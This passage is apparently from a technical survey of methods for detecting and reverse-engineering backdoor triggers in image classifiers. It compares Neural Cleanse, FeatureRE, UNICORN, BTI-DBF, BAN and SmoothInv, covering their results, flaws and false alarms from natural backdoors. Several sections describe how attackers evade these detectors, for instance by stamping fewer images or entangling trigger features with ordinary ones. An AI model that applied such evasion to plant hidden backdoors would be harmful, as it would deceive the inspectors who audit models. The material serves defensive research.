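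When Qiao and colleagues planted a checkerboard trigger, MESA recovered the checkerboard, its inverse with black and white exchanged, and some patterns in between. A single search returns only one of these, and retraining on it may not affect the model's response to the others. The inspector cannot average them either, because a checkerboard and its inverse average to a plain grey square. The checkerboard and its inverse may both have worked because the trigger was stamped at random positions, and a checkerboard shifted by one pixel matches its inverse where the two overlap.

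### Knowing the size in advance

MESA requires the inspector to know the trigger's size. Its generators output a patch of fixed size and shape, so the recovered triggers are the same size for every class, and their size can't indicate which class is the target. Qiao and colleagues compare the triggers' success rates instead. CLIP-Inspector later did the same, with a fixed limit on pixel changes.

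*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, lists the trigger's position and the target class as further things MESA's user must know. The experiments above don't fully support either requirement, because the triggers appeared at random positions and the method found the target class itself. But the generators used the attacker's rule for placing the patch, which a real inspector would have to guess.

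Guessing the wrong patch size carries the same risks as choosing a bad limit in CLIP-Inspector. A patch that is too small may not set off the backdoor, and one that is too large will also work for classes the attacker did not target. Qiao and colleagues suggest giving each pixel its own transparency, as Harikumar and colleagues later did, but did not test the idea.

Larger patches are also harder to model. A 30 by 30 colour patch has 2,700 values, a hundred times as many as a 3 by 3 one. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter tried MESA on six networks trained on two or five ImageNet classes and backdoored with 30 by 30 pixel triggers. The triggers MESA generated worked on 36% to 65% of images. In all six networks, they worked less often than the attacker's trigger but much more often than random crops.

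They found triggers that worked better than the attacker's in all six networks, using their own method and some human help. They put a denoiser in front of the suspect model and averaged its predictions over many noisy copies of an image, which makes adversarial perturbations of the combined system look less like static. In backdoored networks, these perturbations often contained patches of vivid colour. A person then picked out a colour or cropped a region and tried it as a trigger. In one five-class network, the best of these triggers reached 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's.

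Alternative triggers are useful for detection only if the same procedure doesn't also produce working patches on clean networks. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter checked this in a small user study with networks from an early TrojAI round. Five participants used the method to inspect 50 networks and classified 89% correctly. The triggers they made had an average success rate of 97% on backdoored networks and 6% on clean ones. A second group of five, who saw only maps of which image regions influenced the model's output, were right 52% of the time, which is about chance.

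### After the known trigger stops working

Qiao and colleagues judged their repairs by whether the attacker's original trigger still worked. An attacker might bypass such a repair by using a different trigger for the same backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* with four attacks: a BadNets patch, a blended image, a warp and an input-dependent trigger.

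They worked in feature space, where an image x is represented by φ(x), the list of values it produces just before the network's final layer. They averaged φ(x) over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, then subtracted the clean average from the triggered one. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction d. Shifting an image's features along d by as much as the trigger does raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

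If many different changes to an image shift its features along d, then many different triggers can activate the backdoor. To find such changes, Abad and colleagues altered each image x′ to maximise

−loss(f(x′), t) + w · ⟨φ(x′), d⟩

The first term makes the model f predict the target class t. The second measures how far the features lie along d, and w sets its weight. The search can change every pixel, but only by a limited amount.

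They then repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with two published methods. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons in the most harmful way it can find. NAD trains the network to match the internal activity of a clean one.

| Attack | After BAN: attacker's trigger | After BAN: new perturbations | After NAD: attacker's trigger | After NAD: new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
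| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warped | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-dependent | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Success rates near 10% are no better than chance here, so most of these repairs would have passed a test that used only the attacker's trigger. Abad and colleagues also retrained networks on correctly labeled images containing the attacker's exact trigger. That made the trigger ineffective in most cases, but the new perturbations often still worked.

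However, the new perturbations may not use the backdoor at all. Abad and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and ordinary attacks succeed on clean networks too. They did not run their search on clean networks for comparison. On the unrepaired BadNets network, a standard adversarial attack that did not use d moved 98.2% of images into the target class without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255.

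The feature term is a weak safeguard against ordinary adversarial perturbations. In the paper's measurements, moving the features along d mainly raises the final layer's score for the target class. Almost any perturbation that makes the network predict that class is therefore likely to shift the features along d, whether or not it uses the backdoor. Repairing a clean network in the same way would show how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor.

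*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also reports that repaired networks with very low attack success rates can keep traces of the backdoor, which an attacker can reactivate by querying the network. This suggests that a low success rate for the known trigger isn't enough to show that a repair has worked. It is less certain how often the backdoor itself survives.

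Abad and colleagues argue that alternative triggers make detection easier, because the inspector can look for any of them instead of one exact pattern. The MESA results support this for small patches, but the new perturbations don't, because computing d requires the attacker's trigger and there is no evidence that the search would fail on a clean network. Abad and colleagues also found that when they perturbed images to cause any misclassification, the backdoor's target was among the classes the model predicted least often. Detectors such as *TOP*, which look for a class that the model predicts for many perturbed images, would have missed these backdoors.

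### Small patterns that work on clean networks

Natural backdoors, which arise without an attacker, are a major source of false alarms. For example, *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that makes a clean ImageNet network label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, a kind of small bird. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak.

The TrojAI competition had many such cases. One clean network had to distinguish two artificial traffic signs, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A search for a trigger between the two classes recovered something like the second sign's symbol. This pattern was as small as many planted triggers, and two detectors reported the network as backdoored. In the competition's second image round, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

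The number of false alarms depends on the largest trigger the inspector searches for. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so an inspector had to search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels to catch them all. With that limit, a detector called ABS, which first looks for neurons that strongly favour one class, raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

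To find out where natural backdoors come from, Tao and colleagues built patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with other designs. Most still had success rates above 70%. Since the networks shared little except their training images, the backdoors probably come from the data. If one class often contains a texture or shape that other classes lack, different networks will learn to rely on it.

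This also explains why natural backdoors are hard to remove. Pruning removes neurons that clean images barely activate, but a natural backdoor relies on features that the network learned from clean images. Retraining against freshly generated patches worked better. In one network it reduced the success rate of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Retraining had no effect on patterns made by mixing in half of another image.

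### Patterns that are larger than they need to be

An inefficient search can make a natural backdoor look harmless or hide a planted one. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues compared search methods on a clean ImageNet network, searching for patterns that would make it label sea turtles as kangaroos. They counted how many of the image's 50,176 pixels each pattern changed and tested the patterns on new turtle photographs.

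| Search | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | about 27,000 | 28% |
| Neural Cleanse, cut down to its strongest pixels | 822 | 22% |
| Their method | 822 | 70% |

A pattern about as large as a 29 by 29 patch is enough to get most turtle photographs classified as kangaroos, but an inspector who relied on Neural Cleanse would conclude that it takes a change to more than half the image. Each success rate is based on only 50 photographs, but the averages over eight pairs of classes were similar to the rates for this pair, at 42% for Neural Cleanse and 62% for the newer method. The searches aimed for 90% success on the 50 training images used to build each pattern, so much of what Neural Cleanse found evidently didn't carry over to new images.

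Neural Cleanse produces such large patterns because it multiplies a mask by a pattern and adjusts both at once. The best value for one depends on the other, so the search can get stuck in many places. The L1 penalty also allows many faint changes. In a CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse's pattern for turning planes into dogs changed 725 of 1,024 pixels, moving many of them less than a tenth of the way to the pattern's colour. Removing these faint changes lowered the success rate.

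The newer method, which CLIP-Inspector's tests included under the name Pixel Backdoor, drops the mask. It gives each colour value two adjustable numbers, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening:

change = ½(tanh(b₊) + 1) · max − ½(tanh(b₋) + 1) · max

where max is the largest possible pixel value. The function tanh flattens out towards −1 and 1, so each half of the formula tends to settle near either no change or the maximum change. A single tanh would settle at full brightening or full darkening, and no change would be an unstable point between them. With two, a pixel can settle at no change, which is what most pixels in a small patch need. For planes and dogs, the resulting pattern changed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of images, compared with 66% for Neural Cleanse's 725 pixels.

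Smaller recovered triggers help detection only if the target class's trigger shrinks more than the others. This apparently happened with WaNet's warped triggers. On four published backdoored networks, the anomaly index rose from 1.03–1.74 with Neural Cleanse to 2.25–3.15 with the new search, putting all four above the cutoff of 2. On 300 TrojAI networks with polygon triggers, using the new search in an existing detector raised its accuracy by only 2%, from nearly 90%. A better search also finds smaller natural backdoors. The 39-pixel pattern, about the size of a 6 by 6 patch, came from a clean network, so treating any small trigger as proof of an attack would have caused a false alarm.

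### Separating planted from natural patterns

Since size can't always separate planted backdoors from natural ones, Liu and colleagues compare the features involved. For a source class and a target class, their method looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the predictions. These neurons represent the normal difference between the classes. The method then finds the corresponding set for source images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, as they did for the blue octagons, the trigger resembles the target class and is probably natural. If they differ, the network is responding to something mostly unrelated to the target class, which suggests that somebody planted the backdoor.

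Used as a second check after ABS on TrojAI networks and several others, this method removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms. It also increased missed backdoors by up to 30%, because some planted triggers resembled natural features so closely that the check filtered them out.

An inspector who has another network for the same task can also test the recovered pattern on it. Natural backdoors often transfer between networks trained on the same data, and *BackWeak* notes that universal adversarial perturbations often do too. Planted triggers usually don't transfer, and those of Abad and colleagues succeeded at close to the chance rate on clean networks. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) likewise treats a small pattern that strongly predicts a class in one network, but not in others, as a sign that the network has learned something unnatural. The test needs a second network that the same attacker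 has not backdoored, which the inspector may not have.

Both checks assume that a planted trigger differs from the features of ordinary images, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet's training images and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then pushed the network towards predicting "cat". A clean dataset in which cats happened to wear hats could have had the same effect. Similarly, an unaltered ImageNet classifier tended to predict "tennis ball" when a tennis ball was added to an image.

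Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack. Their argument concerns finding stamped images in a training set, but an inspector with only the trained network has even less information. They give the hat as an example of a trigger that violates Neural Cleanse's assumption about size but looks ordinary to a person.

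## Generating whole stamped images from separated features

If no detector can work without an assumption about the data or the attack, the inspector needs an assumption that few attackers will violate. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and GangSweep make assumptions about pixels, such as that the trigger is small or that one perturbation works on many images. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers instead assumed that a backdoored network responds to its trigger through features largely separate from those it uses to recognise objects. Under this assumption, a generator may change the whole image, as long as it changes the features that respond to the trigger.

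### Changes that a mask and a pattern cannot express

In the stamping formula, each pixel of the stamped image depends only on the pixel at the same position in the clean image, but a warp can take the value from a different position. For example, a warp that moves everything one pixel to the right gives each pixel the value of its left-hand neighbour. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in two images, but its left-hand neighbour has a brightness of 20 in one and 240 in the other, the warp changes the pixel to 20 in the first image and 240 in the second. The stamping formula gives that pixel the same value in both images for any mask m and pattern t.

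Photo filters and other style changes cause similar problems. The formula multiplies the difference between two images at any pixel by 1 − m, which is never more than 1, so it can't express a filter that increases contrast. It can express a uniform tint with an opacity of 0.3, but a test for unusually small triggers would miss it, because on a 32 by 32 pixel image the tint's mask has an L1 norm of 307, compared with 16 for an opaque 4 by 4 patch.

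GangSweep's generator can't darken pixels, and its persistence test doesn't suit triggers that warp the image. When a warp bends a picture of a car, the pixels that change follow that car's outlines, so adding the same changes to another picture doesn't warp it.

A network that takes a clean image and outputs the whole stamped version avoids these limits. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, the three generator-based methods described below, all use a U-Net, which compresses an image in stages and then rebuilds it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the compressing stages to the rebuilding ones. Each output pixel can depend on many input pixels. But a network this flexible could also redraw a cat as a dog, which would change a clean classifier's prediction too, so the inspector needs constraints that steer the network towards the backdoor.

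### FeatureRE: a few features with fixed values

Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), based their constraint on the fact that a trigger works whatever else is in the picture. They reasoned that stamped images must therefore share nearly the same values in some of the network's features, while the other features vary with the image's content. They planted six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks and identified the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Most stamped images had similar values in those neurons, while clean images did not.

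Their method, FeatureRE, splits the suspect model at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns features into class scores. A mask m now selects features instead of pixels, and t holds the values that the selected features should take. All feature vectors that have the values t in the selected places form a flat region of feature space, which Wang, Mei and colleagues call a hyperplane. (Strictly, it is a hyperplane only if m selects a single feature.)

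For a candidate target class y, the search adjusts the mask m and a generator F, which turns clean images into stamped ones, to minimise

ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · t)), where t is the average of m · A(F(x)) over the clean images

In each round, F stamps the clean images, the model computes their features, and the averages of the selected features become t. The method then writes t into the features of unstamped images and checks whether B predicts class y. Three limits apply:

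- The stamped image F(x) must stay close to x, with a mean squared error of at most 0.15 on the preprocessed pixels.
- The selected features must vary little from one stamped image to another, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask may select at most 5% of the features. In a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10, that is about 410 of 8,192.

FeatureRE repeats this for every candidate class and flags the model as backdoored if the success rate for any class exceeds 80%. It evaluates each class separately, so it needs neither an outlier test nor untargeted classes as a baseline. It measures the success rate on features with t written into them, which is weaker evidence than success on the stamped images.

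Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE with ten clean images per class and included DeepInspect in the comparison. For each attack they used 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Found by DeepInspect | Found by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Warped | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Input-dependent | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

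DeepInspect raised two false alarms in each group of clean networks and FeatureRE raised one. DeepInspect did well on patch triggers here, unlike in *TrojanZoo*, but poorly on every trigger that a single additive pattern can't express. FeatureRE became much less accurate with fewer than ten images per class.

An attacker who knows the method can train the network so that its response to the trigger depends on the rest of the image. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65% on patches. It also lowered the backdoored network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

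### UNICORN: a mask and a pattern in another space

The same group took a different route in a second method. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and the pattern but let the search choose the representation to which they apply. They define a stamped image as

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

where φ rewrites the image in another form and φ⁻¹ converts it back. For a patch, φ leaves the image as it is and the formula reduces to the usual one. A filter that removes all colour shows what φ can add. In terms of red, green and blue, each new value depends on all three old ones, so no mask and pattern will do. But if φ rewrites each pixel as hue, saturation and brightness, the filter simply sets saturation to zero, and the mask is 1 for saturation and 0 for the rest.

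The inspector doesn't know which φ fits the attack, so UNICORN learns it. One U-Net, P, approximates φ, and another, Q, approximates its inverse. The search adjusts P, Q, m and t so that the classifier assigns the stamped images to the candidate class, under several constraints. Q must undo P almost exactly. The mask may cover at most 10% of the values in the new representation. The stamped image must score at least 0.85 against the original on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

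The last constraint, as in FeatureRE, concerns features. A second mask selects about 10% of them. UNICORN combines the selected features from a stamped image with the rest from a different, clean image, and the model must still predict the candidate class from the mixture. Without this constraint, the recovered triggers' average success rate on one type of network fell from 94% to 65%.

UNICORN declares a model backdoored if the recovered trigger for any class succeeds on more than 90% of images. In tests with 20 backdoored networks per attack, it detected 19 with patch triggers, 20 with photo-filter triggers and 18 with warp triggers. In each case, it also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. Neural Cleanse detected 19, 2 and 8 of the backdoored networks, respectively. Both methods search every class, but UNICORN trains two networks for each one, so it took 2.7 times as long.

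### How much the separation proves

Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested the separation with the real trigger. In a network with a patch backdoor, they kept the features most sensitive to the trigger and replaced the rest with features from 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target class 95.3% of the time.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because they report no comparison with an untargeted class. In a ResNet18, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so every class score is a sum of contributions from individual features. If a few features contribute enough to one class's score, the network predicts that class regardless of the other features. This is as true of "truck" in a clean network as it is of a backdoor's target class. A backdoor should differ in that a small change to the image is enough to produce those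 feature values. Both methods therefore still depend on limiting how much the stamped image may differ from the original, and a loose limit will produce false alarms.

### BTI-DBF: starting from the clean features

FeatureRE and UNICORN look for the backdoor's features, which the inspector knows nothing about in advance. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with the features that the model needs for clean images, because the inspector has clean images. The remaining features should include the backdoor's. The method, BTI-DBF, has two steps.

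The first step finds a mask over the features. The model again consists of a part S_a that computes the features and a part S_b that computes the class scores. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each feature. For clean images x with correct labels y, the search chooses m to minimise the sum of

ℓ(y, S_b(m · S_a(x))) − ℓ(y, S_b((1 − m) · S_a(x)))

The first loss is small if the model classifies the image correctly from the masked features alone. The second is subtracted, so the total, which the search minimizes, falls when the model fails on the remaining features. For example, if the masked features give the right class a probability of 0.9 and the remaining ones give it 0.05, the losses are 0.11 and 3.00, and the total is −2.89.

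The second step freezes the mask and trains a U-Net generator G to minimise the sum over the clean images of

‖m · (S_a(x) − S_a(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) · (S_a(x) − S_a(G(x)))‖, subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

The output G(x) is a complete stamped image. It should match the clean image in the features the mask selects and differ from it as much as possible in the others. Suppose a layer has four features, the mask selects the first two, and a clean image gives the values 5, 3, 0 and 1. If the generated image gives 5, 3, 4 and 1, the loss is 0 − 4 = −4. If it gives 1, 3, 0 and 1, the loss is 4 − 0 = 4, because the generator has changed a feature that belongs to the object.

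The trigger for an image x is the difference G(x) − x, and it can be different for every image. Its size is no longer evidence of a backdoor, because the inspector sets the limit τ in advance. Whenever the difference exceeds τ, training stops optimising the features and instead moves the generated image closer to the original. On CIFAR-10 the method worked best with τ between 0.2 and 0.3 and could do worse outside that range. The scale of these numbers is unclear. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a white 2 by 2 square on a black colour image has an L2 norm of 3.5, so Xu, Huang and colleagues must have rescaled either the distance or the pixels for their generator to be able to draw it.

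### Why BTI-DBF needs no loop over classes

Neither formula contains a target class. The first uses the correct labels of clean images, and the second compares features regardless of which class the model predicts. The inspector therefore trains one generator, runs its stamped images through the suspect model, and takes the most frequent prediction as the target class. A network with 1,000 classes then requires one search instead of 1,000.

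The shortcut depends on the backdoor being the easiest way to disturb the remaining features. It also makes the method output a target class for any model, since even a clean network predicts some class most often. Xu, Huang and colleagues designed BTI-DBF to repair models and clean up incoming images, and they give no rule for declaring a model free of backdoors. An inspector has to add one, such as a minimum share of stamped images that must be classified the same way. Such a rule would miss a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one, because no single prediction would dominate.

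The table shows how often each method named the right target class in CIFAR-10 networks that all had backdoors. Each method ran five times on each of the ten networks trained per attack. A random guess would be right 10% of the time. BppAttack, in the last row, reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
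| Blended noise | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Warped | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-dependent | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

BTI-DBF also identified the right class in 94% to 100% of trials on traffic signs and on 100 ImageNet classes. It took about 60 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. It used 5% of the training set as clean images (2,500 for CIFAR-10), although Xu, Huang and colleagues found that 1% still gave good results.

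The method relies heavily on the mask. Without the first step, when the generator could change any feature, the method identified the right class in only 22% to 68% of trials. The choice of layer also matters. With features from the 11th of 17 layers, the method found the target of warped triggers in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for the last layer.

An attacker who knows about BTI-DBF would try to make backdoor and ordinary features overlap. Xu, Huang and colleagues tried two such attacks, including one that trains the network to classify clean images correctly from the remaining features as well. After repair with BTI-DBF, which repeats the search five times as the network changes, the triggers worked on fewer than 2% of images. These tests measured only the repair, not whether the method had identified the right target.

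### A mask that fills with ones

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that the first step of BTI-DBF is flawed because its formula does not penalise large masks. If every value of m is 1, the model keeps all its features and classifies clean images as well as before, so the first loss is low. The remaining features are then all zero, so the model fails on them, which the second term rewards. This mask therefore satisfies both terms without separating any features.

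The measurements fit this account. In one CIFAR-10 network, the mask reached an L1 norm of 8,189 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.30. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has the same loss, the natural logarithm of 10, so the model was predicting at chance, with no backdoor features biasing its predictions.

A full mask also makes the second step fail. It leaves no features to change, so the generator's loss only penalizes changes to the masked features, and the generator can minimize that loss by returning the clean image.

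The repair is to add λ · ‖m‖₁ to the formula for the mask, just as Neural Cleanse penalises its pixel mask. Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the masks with and without this penalty:

| Attack | Mask norm without penalty | Mask norm with penalty | Loss on remaining features without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 8,054 | 2,259 | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Blended noise | 8,118 | 2,085 | 2.22 | 0.20 |
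| Warped | 7,703 | 7,401 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| Input-dependent | 7,895 | 7,899 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 7,260 | 7,148 | 2.78 | 2.80 |

The penalty had almost no effect on the last three attacks. For patches and blended noise, it shrank the mask to about a quarter of its maximum, but the features outside the mask then classified clean images well, with a loss of 0.26, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.77 for the correct class. The mask had therefore divided the features into two groups that could each recognise the objects, rather than isolating the backdoor. This still helps the generator, which now has features to change.

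Small changes in the penalty's strength, λ, can greatly change the mask's norm. In the example network, the norm was 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. Xu, Liu and colleagues used 0.75. An inspector can at least watch the norm while adjusting λ, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### Simple patches may be harder to separate

In the table, patches and blended noise appear to leave weaker traces in feature space than more elaborate triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues see this as a general weakness of feature-based detectors, which rely on a pronounced difference between backdoor and ordinary features and so can miss the oldest and simplest attack.

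The share of training images that carry the trigger also affects how distinct it is. When the same researchers varied this share for the BadNets patch, the loss on the remaining features was 0.35 with 5% of images stamped, 2.06 with 10%, and 4.27 with half, which is well above the level of guessing. An attacker can therefore make a patch less distinct by stamping fewer images, and has good reason to do so. At 1%, the patch still worked on 98.7% of images, and the network was more accurate on clean images than at any higher share.

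### Testing with noise in the neurons

BAN, the detector that Xu, Liu and colleagues built in response, generates no images. It disturbs the network's own weights. For each neuron it multiplies the weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers limited by a bound ε. Thirty steps of gradient ascent choose the values that raise the loss on clean images the most. (BAN's repair method uses the same noise.)

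This noise should spread a clean network's errors over many classes. In a backdoored network, some neurons form a shortcut to the target class, and disturbing them should push images of every class towards it. The effect varied from run to run, so BAN strengthens it with the penalised mask. It feeds clean images to the disturbed network and keeps only the features outside the mask. If the resulting predictions concentrate in one class, BAN flags the model as backdoored and reports that class as the target.

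In a small test on simple four-layer networks, the disturbed backdoored network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, while the clean network assigned 419, or about 8%. Abad and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they perturbed images, so noise in the neurons evidently reaches the shortcut in a way that ordinary adversarial perturbations may not.

BAN needs only 1% of the training set and doesn't loop over classes. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network and 19 minutes on a network with 200 ImageNet classes. On the ImageNet network, BTI-DBF took 97 minutes and FeatureRE would have needed more than 400 hours. But BAN gives the inspector no trigger to look at and no stamped images for retraining. The inspector must also choose ε, because too much noise destroys the network's weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues used 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for their largest images.

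### The four methods on the same models

Xu, Liu and colleagues ran all these detectors on the same CIFAR-10 ResNet18 networks, 20 backdoored with each attack and 20 clean. The table shows how many networks each method flagged as backdoored.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
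| Blended noise | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warped | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-dependent | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without a penalty on the mask, BTI-DBF missed all the blended triggers and most of the patches. Adding the penalty clearly fixed this problem. Neural Cleanse was still as good as any other method on patches and blended noise, but it found none of the input-dependent triggers.

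False alarms are a bigger concern when other network designs are included. On 60 clean networks of three designs, UNICORN raised 20 false alarms, FeatureRE 10, the repaired BTI-DBF 9 and BAN none. On larger images, with ten networks in each group, BAN again made no errors. The repaired BTI-DBF found 6 of the 10 warped triggers on Tiny-ImageNet and 9 of 10 on the 200 ImageNet classes.

These figures depend heavily on settings that Xu, Liu and colleagues chose. FeatureRE's default limits were so tight that it failed even on BadNets patches, so they relaxed them. The tight defaults may also explain why FeatureRE did so badly in the earlier test by Xu, Huang and colleagues, who had kept them. UNICORN's default limits were too loose, and it found a working trigger for every model, including the clean ones, as one would expect if the limits on the image are mainly what distinguishes a backdoor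 from an ordinary weakness. For BTI-DBF, Xu, Liu and colleagues must have supplied their own rule for turning its output into a verdict.

The two groups also report very different results for BTI-DBF. Xu, Huang and colleagues found the target of blended triggers in every trial, whereas Xu, Liu and colleagues detected none of them with the original method. The attacks differed slightly, since one blended in noise at 10% and the other at 20%, and naming the target of a model known to be backdoored is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

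Xu, Liu and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to hide the difference between backdoor and ordinary features. BAN and the repaired BTI-DBF detected all 40 networks backdoored with these attacks. FeatureRE and UNICORN worked against one attack but missed every network backdoored with the other, which combines input-dependent triggers with a single source class.

### Defences limited by the quality of the reconstruction

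In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) object to building a defence on a reconstructed trigger. They ran BTI-DBF on two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. It recovered the BadNets patch well enough for a second generator to remove the patch from stamped images. For the blended trigger, the recovered pattern looked very different from the planted one, and the second generator failed to clean the images. They argue that such failures are inherent to the approach, because the inspector has no prior knowledge of the trigger and a defence can't be better than the reconstruction it relies on.

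They also warn that the search may return adversarial perturbations, or "pseudo-triggers", instead of the real trigger. A generator that learns to remove a pseudo-trigger may damage the objects in clean images and leave the real trigger in place. Their own method, REFINE, puts every incoming image through a trained transformation and reassigns the model's output labels to match. It doesn't reconstruct a trigger or decide whether the model has a backdoor.

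Chen, Shao and colleagues support the criticism with example pictures but don't measure how often reconstruction fails. A reconstruction that matches poorly in pixels can also match well in features. When Xu, Huang and colleagues compared recovered and real stamped images in feature space, BTI-DBF came closer to the blended trigger than any of the five other methods they tested. An inaccurate trigger can still reveal a backdoor, but a pseudo-trigger can cause a false alarm. A generator that can redraw the whole image has more ways to produce a pseudo-trigger than a search for a small patch does.

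## Searching inside a pretrained image generator

A search that can set every pixel freely often finds adversarial noise instead of a trigger. An inspector can rule out much of this noise by searching only among patterns that look like images. A diffusion model trained on millions of photographs can limit the search this way because it almost never produces noise when unguided. Steering it towards a class therefore searches far fewer patterns than varying every pixel. The inspector can also reuse the same generator for every suspect model, whereas GangSweep, FeatureRE and BTI-DBF train new generators for each one.

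Using this limit means assuming that the trigger, or something else that activates the backdoor, looks enough like part of an image for the search to find it.

### Recovering a trigger from one photograph

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, used the diffusion model only to remove noise. Their method, SmoothInv, relies on the gradients of robust networks, which resist adversarial perturbations. Changing an image along an ordinary network's gradient towards the class "dog" produces static, but using a robust network's gradient brings out visible features of dogs. A backdoored network has learned its trigger as one more feature of the target class, so following the gradient of a robust version of that network towards the target class should bring out the trigger.

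Backdoored networks aren't usually robust, so SmoothInv averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of the image, as Sun and Kolter had done in their earlier work with Agarwal:

G(x) = average of F(T(x + δ)) over 40 random draws of δ

Here F gives the suspect model's class probabilities and δ is Gaussian noise. T is either a diffusion model that removes the noise or no change at all. Starting from one clean image x, gradient descent looks for the perturbation p that minimises

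−log G(x + p; t), subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε

where t is the candidate target class. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values stops working on the noisy copies, so the search has to find something sturdier. It uses no mask and no penalty on size. For each image, Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of ε and noise level and kept the perturbation that worked best.

The experiments used four backdoored networks that take 224-by-224-pixel images. The table shows how often a pattern recovered from one photograph worked on other photographs, averaged over ten starting images. "Plain gradient search" is the same search without the noise.

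| Planted trigger | Success of planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | Plain gradient search | SmoothInv with denoiser | SmoothInv without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Square, 900 pixels | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Pattern of 9 pixels | 99.3% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| Single pixel | 79.7% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 99.5% |

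Averaging over noise accounts for all of SmoothInv's advantage over the plain search. The diffusion model made the result worse on every network. Sun and Kolter say this is because the planted trigger itself works less well once the denoiser has processed the image.

They then planted a trigger that a denoiser should handle especially badly, a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random noise. The trigger worked on every image without the denoiser but on none with it, even at the lowest noise level. A diffusion model removes what doesn't belong in a photograph, and that can include a backdoor's trigger. Without the denoiser, SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked on 64.8% of images with ε = 10 and 91.2% with ε = 20.

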